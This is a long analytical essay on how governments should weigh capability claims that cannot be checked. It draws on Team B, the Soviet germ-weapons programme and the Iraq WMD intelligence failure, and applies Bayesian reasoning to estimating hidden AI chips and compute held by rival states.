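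The Soviet programme is another example, from the other side. Moscow did not believe that the United States had given up biological weapons. The press had watched the Americans destroy their stocks, and in August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured the former weapons laboratories, but its leader complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas reports that scientists in the Soviet programme had to attend KGB briefings, where they heard that the Americans were still developing such weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Military intelligence habitually exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals get money for projects they favoured. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known the truth.

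Until 1971 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to feed Moscow false hints of a secret American programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, which says that this may have reinforced the Soviet belief in such a programme. The book also suggests that the false belief led the Soviets to make more anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Leitenberg later concluded that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Fear of a nonexistent American programme still helped to justify the Soviet one, though it is unclear how much.

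A government that speeds up its own AI projects in case a rival has a secret one gives that rival reason for the same fear. The cost of the rival's reaction therefore belongs in *C*. In the example, *p* is 0.26 and the loss is ten times the original cost, so the expected loss is 2.6 times that cost. Preparation stops being worthwhile if the rival's reaction would add more than 1.6 times the original cost.

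Refusing to prepare depends on prior beliefs just as much as planning does, so defenders of planning have a good answer to the complaint about those beliefs. An official who ignores a possible capability is acting as if *p* were below the threshold, and a weak search is no better evidence for that assumption than for alarm.

Their answer to the danger of provoking a rival is less complete. *C* differs between measures, so the same doubtful evidence can justify fixing software flaws yet fall far short of justifying sabotage or a crash programme. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took a measured step of this kind in March 2025, when it told organisations to finish moving to new encryption by 2035. Nobody had shown a quantum computer that could break the old encryption, but a rival could store messages and read them once it had one. New encryption threatens nobody, but other defensive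 work can look much more like an attack. Scientists who want to defend against an engineered microbe may have to study how one would spread, and a team testing whether AI can break into its own country's power grid learns things that would help it break into another country's.

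## The case for discounting capability claims that nobody can check

Anyone who plans against a hidden capability has to estimate how likely it is to exist. Sceptics argue that when nobody has been able to check the capability, this estimate is mostly an opinion about the rival's character and deserves no more weight than a guess about its motives.

Analysts with little evidence tend to rely on assumptions about what the rival wants, as Yarhi-Milo found in American estimates of the Soviet Union. Their estimates then sound much firmer than the assumptions behind them. "They have 200,000 hidden chips" sounds as if somebody has counted the chips, so people are less likely to argue with it than with "they want to dominate us", which they recognize as an opinion.

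A capability claim that nobody can check is hard to give up, because an analyst who assumes that the rival hides things well expects to find nothing. The analyst may even treat an empty search as evidence of good hiding. Under Bayes' rule, an analyst who sets the detection probability *d* at zero learns nothing from an empty search, so a suspicion of 0.30 stays at 0.30. If there are no false alarms, an empty search should never raise the suspicion, because a search always comes back empty when there is no hidden site and cannot be more likely to do so when there is one.

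A rival's silence can be suspicious if an innocent rival would have said something. Flerov was right to be alarmed when physicists stopped publishing on fission, because they would have kept publishing if there were no bomb project. But a country without a secret data centre has no way to show that it doesn't have one.

### Team B and the missing submarine detector

In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders, proposed that independent experts use the government's secret data on Soviet nuclear forces to write a competing estimate. The board thought the National Intelligence Estimates were too complacent. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning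 Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) describes three outside groups, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually means the group on objectives.

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led Team B. Its members included the retired general Daniel Graham and the RAND analyst Thomas Wolfe, and Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz were among its advisers. Team B acknowledged in its CIA report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), that the organisers had deliberately picked people with a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies held. The team had at most twelve weeks to do its work. The Senate committee later called outside review legitimate, but found that the choice of members had predetermined the outcome.

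The CIA based its estimates mainly on what satellites and listening posts could detect, such as missile silos and test flights. Team B objected that these "hard" data showed what the Soviet Union had built but not why, and that analysts filled the gap by assuming Soviet leaders thought like Americans, an error it called mirror-imaging. Team B gave more weight to Soviet history, doctrine and political writing. It concluded that Moscow wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and interpreted the hardware accordingly. Farley (2004), in *Team B*, calls this method "inferring capabilities from intentions".

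Its treatment of submarine detection is a good example. American missile submarines were meant to survive a surprise attack, so a Soviet ability to find them would have been alarming. The Soviet navy lagged in sonar, but since the mid-1960s it had heavily researched other methods, such as detecting a submarine's wake or its magnetic field. The official 1975 estimate was that the Soviets had little chance of finding and tracking the submarines in the open ocean within ten years.

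Team B had evidence of the research but none of a working system. It reasoned that Moscow considered neutralising the submarines one of its highest priorities and had spent heavily on it. It therefore found that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand", and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret.

A simpler explanation was that the problem was hard and the research had not succeeded, which explains the missing system at least as well as a hidden success does. Team B's final position was more modest than the reasoning for a hidden success. It asked for a neutral scientific review that included evidence the US Navy kept to itself, and insisted only that the chance of Soviet success was not zero. That was fair, but the same is true of almost any capability, so it gives a government little help in choosing what to prepare for. In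 a separate statement to the Senate report, Senator Gary Hart saw real value in worst-case analysis but wanted the official estimate to give the director's best judgement of what was likely.

In the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and specialist on Soviet forces, later compared the estimates with the record and found that the feared anti-submarine threat never arose. The Soviets did make some progress. According to a CIA study from the early 1970s, described in Hackaday's *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020), their best hope was to find a single submarine and follow it. They fitted wake detectors to attack submarines, and according to GeoGarage (2017), one such submarine reportedly trailed an American missile submarine for six days. But following one submarine is far from being able to find the whole fleet. Stefanick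 (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, still considers American missile submarines extremely difficult to detect.

Team B's other forecasts also overstated the threat. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was 235. It saw a relentless military buildup just as Soviet leaders were slowing the growth of military spending. Garthoff concludes that nearly all its criticisms of the official estimate were wrong.

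Team B still has defenders. Pipes (1986) argues in *Team B* that American scientists had projected their own ideas about deterrence onto the Soviet Union, whose military journals were discussing how to win a nuclear war. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) maintains that some of the analytical faults Team B identified persist.

They have a point about method, because the CIA's analysts had also relied on assumptions about motives, which led them to err in the opposite direction in the 1960s. Garthoff recounts that the analysts thought Moscow wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. In 1964 they predicted 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but the actual number was 1,371. Sceptics should therefore discount unchecked reassurance as readily as unchecked alarm. Satellites could count missile silos, however, and the official count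 was right by 1970, whereas photographs could not have corrected a belief in a secret submarine detector in the same way.

### How exaggerated threats survive public debate

Political scientists call the exaggeration of foreign dangers threat inflation. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, applies the term to claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible. Kaufmann also includes a series of worst-case assertions about unrelated questions, double standards in weighing evidence, and circular logic, in which officials treat a rival's hostility and its weapons as evidence for each other.

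Open debate ought to expose such reasoning, and Kaufmann asks why it failed to do so before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Much of the answer is that the White House controls secret information. It alone has access to all American intelligence, so it can publish the analyses that help its case and keep the rest classified. Shortly before Congress voted on the war, the White House released part of an intelligence estimate but withheld forty caveats and dissents that readers without a security clearance could not have known existed.

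Leaks can have a similar effect. The Senate committee found that garbled, one-sided accounts of the Team B exercise had reached the newspapers while the underlying evidence stayed secret.

The press and the legislature are supposed to correct the government, but they have less information than it does, and politicians fear looking soft on national security. Kaufmann found that none of the more than 130 members of Congress who attended hearings between July and October 2002 questioned the administration's claims about Saddam Hussein's intentions or the nuclear threat. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) criticised parliaments, most of the American media and think tanks for similar failures.

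Scholars disagree about the cause. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007), by the political scientist Jane Cramer, argues that a militarised idea of patriotism, which silenced the war's opponents, explains what happened better than presidential power and public fear after the attacks of September 2001. Cramer and Trevor Thrall later edited a book comparing psychological, political and other explanations of threat inflation.

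Most of this work concerns threats that turned out to be exaggerated, so it explains how a false claim can persist but not how often unchecked claims are false. The Soviet germ-weapons programme, which turned out to be real, is a reason not to assume that they usually are.

### Who gains from high and low estimates of Chinese AI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that China was racing towards human-level AI, and that American belief in such a race was itself dangerous.

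The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* argues that threat inflation persists because a few groups gain a lot from it, while the costs are spread across everyone else. In the dispute over Chinese AI, however, organised interests push capability estimates both up and down.

American AI companies can cite China's strength to argue for lighter rules. In March 2025 OpenAI told the American government that America's lead was narrow and shrinking, in a submission that also asked for relief from state laws and freedom to train on copyrighted work. Nvidia loses sales to export controls, so it benefits if officials believe China will catch up without its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, then softened this to say China was "nanoseconds behind".

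Nvidia has the opposite interest when the subject is smuggling, because reports of missing chips lead to calls for stricter export controls. Anthropic supports such controls and competes with Chinese developers. In 2025 it wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters, and Nvidia dismissed the claims as "tall tales".

Officials who defend the export controls benefit from low estimates of Chinese production. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the controls at the US Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. His figure is hard to reconcile with Cottier and Bye's estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by March 2026.

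Chinese companies have mixed motives too. Huawei wants customers at home to trust its chips, but boasting about them may provoke tighter controls abroad. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in June 2025 that the United States exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that its chips were still a generation behind. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years. Such statements could put off customers and investors, which makes them more credible than boasts, but they may also reassure foreign governments that are considering new restrictions.

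An interested party may still be right, but a claim that it would have made either way tells outsiders almost nothing.

### When refusing inspection is evidence

Defenders of planning reply that secrecy is a kind of evidence, because an actor with nothing to hide could let inspectors in. Pipes mocked American scientists for accepting the excuse that the Soviet Union refused inspection only because Russians had always been secretive.

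How much a refusal reveals depends on how often innocent parties refuse as well. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after a refusal = odds before × (chance that a guilty party refuses / chance that an innocent party refuses)

Suppose there is initially a 0.30 probability that a state has a hidden capability, and that a state with one would refuse inspection 95 per cent of the time. A refusal raises the probability only to about 0.34 if innocent states would refuse 80 per cent of the time, but to about 0.80 if they would refuse just 10 per cent of the time.

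Innocent parties often refuse inspections that would expose something else they want to protect, such as a military base or a trade secret. They may also be hiding weakness. The Soviet Union rejected President Eisenhower's proposal for mutual aerial inspection in 1955, and during the missile gap its secrecy concealed how few missiles it had. It was also secretive about both the germ weapons it had and its largely failed search for a way to find American submarines. The excuse that Pipes mocked is therefore somewhat plausible. When a state refuses nearly all inspections, one more refusal reveals little, but it shouldn't reassure anyone either.

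A selective refusal is more informative than a blanket one. In 1992 North Korea let international inspectors into its declared nuclear sites, and their samples suggested it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. Early the next year the inspectors asked to see two waste sites that could have settled the question. North Korea refused, and soon announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the sites had supported its account, it would have had a strong reason to open them.

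Refusing an inspection is also stronger evidence when the inspection would protect unrelated secrets, when refusing has serious consequences for the party refusing, or when others in the same position have agreed. An AI company that won't let outsiders examine its unreleased model may be guarding trade secrets, so its refusal is weak evidence that the model is unusually capable. The evidence would be stronger if the inspectors had offered to test the model without seeing its parameters or training methods, and the company's main competitors had already accepted.

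## Iraq's alleged weapons, 1991 to 2004

The American and British governments' main public argument for invading Iraq in March 2003 was a claim about its capabilities. They said Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In fact, Iraq had destroyed nearly all its banned weapons in 1991, but had then spent years obstructing the inspectors who could have confirmed this.

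After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than 1,200 people, searched the country and questioned its former leaders. Former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman led a presidential commission, known as the WMD Commission, that examined the American intelligence. In a letter included in the commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), they told President George W. Bush that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

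### What outsiders missed before 1991

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected its declared nuclear material. The inspectors' job was to check what Iraq had declared, so they missed the weapons work elsewhere.

American intelligence did little better. According to the commission's Iraq chapter, *Case Study*, analysts judged in November 1990 that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had been pursuing several ways to enrich uranium and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected. They had also estimated that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, but Iraq later admitted to making 30,165 litres.

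Before 1991, analysts treated their failure to find a programme as a sign that none existed, although their detection probability *d* was low. After the surprise of 1991, they expected Iraq to hide things well, and in 2002 they worried about being surprised again. This was reasonable, but the low *d* of 1990 applied to satellites and visits to declared sites. From 1991 inspectors had the right to go almost anywhere in the country, so their searches warranted a higher *d*.

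### Weapons destroyed without witnesses

The UN Security Council's ceasefire terms of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under international supervision before it could freely export oil again. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA handled the nuclear programme.

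Iraq declared some of its missiles and chemical weapons and hid the rest. UNSCOM often gave a day's notice of its early visits, so officials could remove material and bring it back later. But the inspections were more thorough than Saddam Hussein had expected. In July 1991, according to the Iraq Survey Group, he ordered his son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons programmes, to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons. No UN inspectors watched the destruction, and Iraq failed to document it. Amir al-Saadi, a presidential adviser, later said the decision had harmed Iraq as much as the invasion of Kuwait had.

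Iraq had destroyed the weapons along with the best evidence that they were gone. It also continued to hide documents and the purpose of its main germ-weapons plant, Al Hakam. Early in 1995 UNSCOM confronted officials with evidence that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium in 1988 than its small civilian biotechnology industry could use. On 1 July Iraq admitted producing germ agents in bulk but denied putting them into weapons.

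Kamel fled to Jordan that August. Iraqi officials feared that he would reveal the hidden documents, and a crew spent nearly two days burning them. Officials then decided to blame Kamel for hiding them, so trucks carried the remaining three-quarters of the documents to his chicken farm, and officials invited the UN to find them there. Inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as if somebody had just thrown dirt over them. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with germ agents.

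In Jordan, Kamel also told UN inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of all the banned weapons, which was largely true. In August 2002, Vice President Dick Cheney named Kamel as a source for the claim that Iraq had resumed its efforts to get nuclear weapons. The public learned what Kamel had said about the destruction only when *Newsweek* reported it a few weeks before the war.

The boxes of documents ruined the UN's trust in later Iraqi declarations. UNSCOM's inspections became more aggressive, and Iraq concluded that cooperation only brought more scrutiny. It stopped cooperating during 1998, and the inspectors left that December, just before American and British air strikes. In one of the last confrontations, Saddam refused to let them into a Baath Party headquarters. A former official told the survey group that Saddam feared the inspectors could pinpoint his location for American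 bombers, which, if true, would mean the refusal had nothing to do with weapons.

### The estimate of October 2002

For two years after the inspectors left, American analysts saw no firm evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. In December 2000 they still thought Iraq had taken no major steps to do so. They said Iraq could have biological weapons but did not say that it did.

The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 was far more definite. Analysts had "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and thought it probably had a chemical stockpile of up to 500 tonnes. Most agencies had "moderate confidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade, but not before 2007 to 2009. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear question.

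The nuclear judgement depended mainly on an order for aluminium tubes, and the biological one mainly on a single informant.

### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy called 7075-T6. It got samples of the tubes, which were 81 millimetres wide, when a shipment was seized abroad. Iraq could have used them as bodies for artillery rockets, or perhaps as rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the type of uranium that a bomb needs. *Case Study* records how the organisations that examined the order disagreed.

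| Organisation | Likelier use | Technical grounds |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Centrifuges | The alloy, cost and tight manufacturing tolerances seemed excessive for rockets, and the dimensions resembled old centrifuge designs |
| US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center | Centrifuges | The walls seemed too thick and the tolerances too tight for a rocket |
| Department of Energy | Rockets | The tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick to make good centrifuge rotors |
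| State Department's intelligence bureau | Rockets | It agreed with the Department of Energy |
| IAEA | Rockets | The tubes were usable in centrifuges but not directly suited to them |

The Army centre's opinion was influential because it was the government's authority on conventional weapons, but its rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket. Iraq had told the IAEA in 1996 that the rocket used the same alloy as the tubes it was now ordering, and the new tubes had exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness, as those it had used for the rocket. The Department of Energy had published these details in August 2001. Iraq had copied the Nasser 81 from an Italian rocket, the Medusa, and one CIA officer suggested obtaining the Medusa's specifications. The CIA rejected the suggestion in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

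The centrifuge explanation also had problems. Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory showed that the tubes could enrich uranium, but poorly. A prototype centrifuge that Iraq had built with German help before the Gulf War was four to five times as effective. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made with the tubes to produce one bomb a year. It was ordering enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, and the Department of Energy pointed out that no country building its first bombs had ever run that many.

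All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and CIA analysts treated this as important evidence. But its weight depended on how likely each kind of programme was to place this particular order. Suppose, for illustration, that a rocket programme would order tubes of exactly these dimensions nine times out of ten, and a centrifuge programme one time in 20. An analyst who started at even odds should then have concluded that there was about a 5% chance the tubes were for centrifuges.

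The strict standards in the new order did look odd, as the survey group found that Iraq had earlier made the same rockets from tubes that fell short of them. The group still concluded that the new tubes were for rockets, and that engineers under pressure from a demanding minister had tightened the specifications in the hope of making the rockets more accurate. The Department of Energy similarly told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that inexperienced engineers often ask for needless precision when they copy a design.

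The Department of Energy still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, relying on weaker evidence that included reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. These came from forged documents, one of which referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", a date that fell on a Friday. The IAEA recognised them as forgeries as soon as it examined them. One of the department's analysts later admitted to the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding.

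### Curveball

Curveball was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports of his claims that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile factories. German intelligence questioned him and passed on the results, but would not let the Americans question him themselves.

Nobody on the American side checked whether he was honest. The agency's human intelligence service regarded itself as a "conduit" and left that to the analysts, who could judge only whether his story was technically plausible. It was, because he described the equipment in detail and mobile factories would have been a sensible way to avoid inspectors.

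There were early warnings about him. The Germans had said he spoke no English, but an American official who met him in May 2000 found that he spoke it very well and that he was hung over. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it believed much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of people it would normally consider fabricators. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the route that he said the mobile factories took, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to mislead anyone viewing the images.

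Three other sources each gave one report that seemed to confirm the story. American officials already knew that one of them was a fabricator, but nobody had withdrawn his report, so it appeared in the October estimate. Another took back his account in 2003. Curveball's own hundred reports could not confirm one another because they all relied on his word.

Secretary of State Colin Powell described the alleged mobile factories to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. CIA officers had serious doubts about Curveball by then, but Powell did not hear of them. After the invasion, American forces found two trailers that the CIA called probable germ-weapons plants, but the survey group concluded that they were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, and in 2011 he admitted to the *Guardian* that he had made the story up.

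### What the inspectors found

Inspectors returned on 27 November 2002, under a Security Council resolution that gave them access to any site. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which had replaced UNSCOM, carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before it left on 18 March 2003. Inspectors had never visited 88 of these sites before. By 7 March the IAEA had carried out 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites.

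The inspectors found no stockpiles and no active programmes. UNMOVIC did find a few empty chemical munitions, and missiles that flew further than the UN allowed, which Iraq began destroying on 1 March. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, later recalled that searches of sites suggested by intelligence services turned up something in only three cases, and never weapons of mass destruction.

In January Blix told the Security Council that Iraq had still not genuinely accepted disarmament, and that there were strong signs it had made more anthrax than it admitted. In February he said of the missing weapons that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but did not rule them out. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, was more definite, reporting on 7 March that there was no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and that the tubes were probably for rockets.

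The formula from the opening section shows why repeated clean inspections changed few minds in Washington. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation*, Silberman later criticised the agencies for reaching "90 percent certainty" about the weapons. Suppose an official started with a 0.90 probability that Iraq had the weapons, and the inspections found nothing.

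| Assumed *d* of the inspections | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.96 | 0.26 |

Analysts who assumed that Iraq was very good at deception had in effect chosen one of the first two rows. When satellites failed to find a mobile germ factory where a source had placed it, they concluded that Iraq was hiding it. They had some grounds for distrusting photographs, because Iraq had learned to move important equipment out of buildings. In the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), Charles Duelfer, who led the survey group, recalled an Iraqi minister asking in 1994 why Americans always attacked buildings. Inspectors on the ground, unlike satellites, could open doors, take samples and read files.

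Even officials who trusted the inspectors had reason to continue the search, because at a *d* of 0.8 it was still more likely than not that the weapons existed. A second search, equally good and independent of the first, would have raised the combined *d* to 0.96 and lowered the belief that they existed to 0.26. On 7 March Blix told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months, but the invasion began less than two weeks later.

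The right value of *d* also depends on what Iraq might have been hiding. Inspectors would probably have found a centrifuge plant or an active germ-weapons industry in 731 inspections, but they might have missed a few old shells. The *New York Times* reported in 2014 that American troops had found roughly 5,000 chemical munitions in Iraq after the invasion, all made before 1991 and many of them corroded. The UN inspectors and the survey group had both missed most of these, but the munitions were not evidence of the active programme that the United States had alleged.

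### Why Saddam left room for doubt

The survey group reported in September 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no militarily significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report, Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2004) notes that this confirmed what Blix had said in February 2003. If Saddam had no weapons, he had a strong interest in proving it, because sanctions were ruining his economy and the United States was threatening to invade.

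The survey group's main explanation was that Saddam wanted to deter Iran, which he considered Iraq's chief enemy. *Regime Strategic Intent*, the part of its report on his motives, describes his belief that chemical weapons had saved Iraq in the war with Iran in the 1980s. He thought that the UN's failure to reach a clear verdict made Iran hesitate, and that inspections might expose how weak Iraq had become. He had to show that the weapons were gone to get sanctions lifted, but he also wanted Iran to suspect that Iraq still had them.

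Saddam's own government was not sure whether Iraq had the weapons either. He had hinted to his generals that he had something in reserve, and they were shocked when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. One minister could not see why Bush would be so confident without irrefutable evidence, and began to suspect that Saddam had hidden some weapons after all. The Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD* adds that Iraqi scientists kept promising new wonder weapons, so even Saddam may have been unsure.

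Some apparent concealment had other causes. Iraqi officials hid illegal purchases of conventional arms, papers about prisoners and anything that concerned Saddam's family. The army moved equipment to protect it from cruise missiles. In January 2003 commanders had to make sure their units kept no traces of old banned weapons. An outsider who saw trucks leaving a base before an inspection could not tell why they were leaving.

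This account of Saddam's motives is much less certain than the finding that he had no weapons, even though investigators had control of the country and Saddam in custody. Much of it comes from prisoners who feared prosecution, and the survey group acknowledged that Saddam had never discussed deception as a policy. The group also concluded that he meant to rebuild the weapons once sanctions ended, but it found no written plan. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2004) dismissed that conclusion as hearsay and conjecture.

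### The problem of proving a negative

The UN resolutions put the burden of proof on Iraq by requiring it to account for its old weapons. In December 2002 Iraq gave the UN a long declaration saying it had none left, which the American and British governments rejected. The Taipei Times article calls the declaration the most accurate account of the programmes yet compiled, but nobody could have known that from reading it, because Iraq would have submitted much the same text if it still had weapons.

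It is harder for a state to prove that it has no weapons than to prove that it has one, because a sceptic can always suggest another place to search. Records make the task manageable by letting inspectors check whether the number of bombs destroyed matches the number made. Iraq had not recorded the destruction of its bombs, so in early 2003 it was digging up fragments of them for UNMOVIC to count.

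South Africa had done better than Iraq at showing that it had disarmed. It secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them around 1990, and in 1993 it announced this and invited inspectors to go wherever they wished. It had destroyed its weapon designs but kept the operating records of its enrichment plant, so the IAEA could compare the uranium produced with the uranium that remained. South Africa also wanted the world to believe it, and it had no enemy it wanted to keep uncertain, as Iraq did with Iran.

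### Whether the mistake was avoidable

The Robb-Silberman commission found it reasonable to suspect that Iraq had kept some weapons. It criticized analysts for letting this hypothesis become a presumption, so that they began to demand evidence that Iraq did not have weapons. The commission said they should have noticed that their evidence was poor and told policymakers so.

Robert Jervis disagreed with part of this diagnosis in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006). He accepted that analysts had been far too confident and had failed to ask what evidence would count against their conclusions. But he thought their main inference was more plausible at the time than the alternatives, because few people would have guessed that a ruler would give up his weapons and then risk his regime by acting as if he still had them. He thought better methods would have made the analysts less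 confident but would not have led them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed.

The evidence about the aluminium tubes supports the commission's view. The government had the decisive facts in its files, and the Department of Energy interpreted them correctly. Jervis seems closer to the truth on the larger question, because the department still believed Iraq had a nuclear programme after rejecting the main evidence for it. The commission conceded that only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of his decisions to disarm, and that doubts would have remained even if one of them had talked.

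Both accounts concentrate on American analysts, although UNSCOM had come to know more about Iraq than they did. Ellen Laipson, a former senior intelligence official writing for the Arms Control Association, recalls that in the mid- to late 1990s UNSCOM was beginning to doubt that Iraq still had large weapons stocks. American analysts had little new information of their own to challenge that view, but they assumed that a UN body could not be as tough-minded as they were.

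### Uncertainty as a cause of war

A government might attack even if its analysts admitted how little they knew. In Debs and Monteiro's model of hidden arming, a state may attack on inconclusive evidence because its rivals would be tempted to arm if it never did. Some of those attacks will hit rivals that have not armed.

Debs and Monteiro also conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely a state is to launch them against rivals that are not arming. A credible threat of a successful attack deters most rivals from arming, so a larger share of those that come under suspicion are innocent. Their example is Iraq. The United States expected to win quickly, feared what a nuclear weapon would allow Saddam to do, and could not be sure that he was not building one.

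The model explains how a rational, honest government could attack a disarmed state. It explains the timing less well, because in March 2003 the United States could easily have reduced its uncertainty by letting the inspectors continue. Waiting had some drawbacks, such as keeping a large army in Kuwait, but the United States itself estimated that Iraq was at least four years from a nuclear weapon. The Carnegie Endowment similarly calls worst-case planning valid and vital, but says that acting on worst-case assumptions is neither safe nor wise.

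There is also evidence that the decision to invade did not depend on the weapons. In July 2002 the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service returned from Washington and told Prime Minister Tony Blair that people there now regarded military action as inevitable, according to minutes leaked in 2005. Paul Wolfowitz, a former Team B adviser who was then deputy defense secretary, told *Vanity Fair* in 2003 that officials had settled on the weapons as the one reason for war everyone could agree on. If leading officials had already made up their minds, a better estimate might not have stopped them, although it would have made the war harder to justify to Congress and the public.

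The commission found no evidence that political pressure had altered the analysts' judgements, but its remit did not cover how policymakers used the intelligence. Laipson thinks it also defined pressure too narrowly by asking whether anyone had changed an analyst's wording. Analysts knew that war was likely, and their superiors were openly impatient with doubt.

These explanations are compatible, but they apply to different years. Iraq's record of concealment justified strong suspicion in 1998, when the inspectors left, but it was a much weaker reason for certainty in March 2003, after months of inspections. The IAEA was right about the nuclear programme and stated its conclusion plainly. UNMOVIC, which covered chemical and biological weapons, was right mainly in refusing to claim more than it knew.

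### How far the analogy with AI goes

Some of the problems in assessing Iraq's weapons would recur with AI. Chips are at least as ambiguous as aluminium tubes, because the same order could supply a commercial service or a secret military project. Analysts who ask only whether the chips could serve a military project will always find that they could. A detailed story from one well-placed engineer about a hidden data centre would also be tempting to believe, and it would still be a single piece of evidence however many reports were based on it.

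Proving a negative could be harder with AI than it was with Iraq's weapons. A country that has scrapped or resold chips without keeping records will struggle to show that it no longer has them, much as Iraq did with its bombs. A company that says it has deleted a dangerous model will find that even harder to prove, because deletion leaves nothing like the bomb fragments that inspectors could count in Iraq, and the company could have kept a copy on another disk.

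An AI developer, like Saddam, may need to satisfy two audiences. It may want investors and rivals to think its unreleased models are powerful, while assuring regulators that they are not dangerous. Outsiders should then be cautious about treating its boasts or evasions as evidence of what it has.

The National Interest's *Understanding Saddam* asks how analysts can allow for deception without systematically overestimating a rival's weapons. Analysts can partly address this by writing down *d* before a search, along with the result that would lower their suspicion. An analyst who has recorded a *d* of 0.8 cannot easily change it to zero after the search finds nothing.

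The Iraq case differs from AI in other ways. Nobody doubts that the United States and China have advanced AI, so the disagreement is about how much compute each has and how capable its models are. Such an estimate can be off by a factor of two and still be partly right, whereas the Iraq estimate was wrong about almost everything. A frontier AI programme also needs far more equipment than a few germ factories on trucks, which should make it easier to find.

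The UN could impose inspections on Iraq because Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions. No one can impose them on the United States or China, so inspections in either country would need that country's consent. Invading either is also out of the question, which rules out the worst consequence of a mistake about its AI capability, but a mistake could still lead to sabotage or a faster arms race.

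Inspectors in Iraq could have taken a few more months with little added risk, because any Iraqi bomb was years away. An AI developer can finish a much stronger model in that time, so a government that fears such a model will find it harder to wait for inspectors to report.

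## How many AI chips are unaccounted for

Outsiders can estimate how many AI chips exist from what chipmakers publish about their sales, and how many the largest buyers own from what those buyers disclose. Subtracting the chips with known owners from the total gives the number unaccounted for. If anyone has built up a hidden stock, most of it should be among those unaccounted-for chips.

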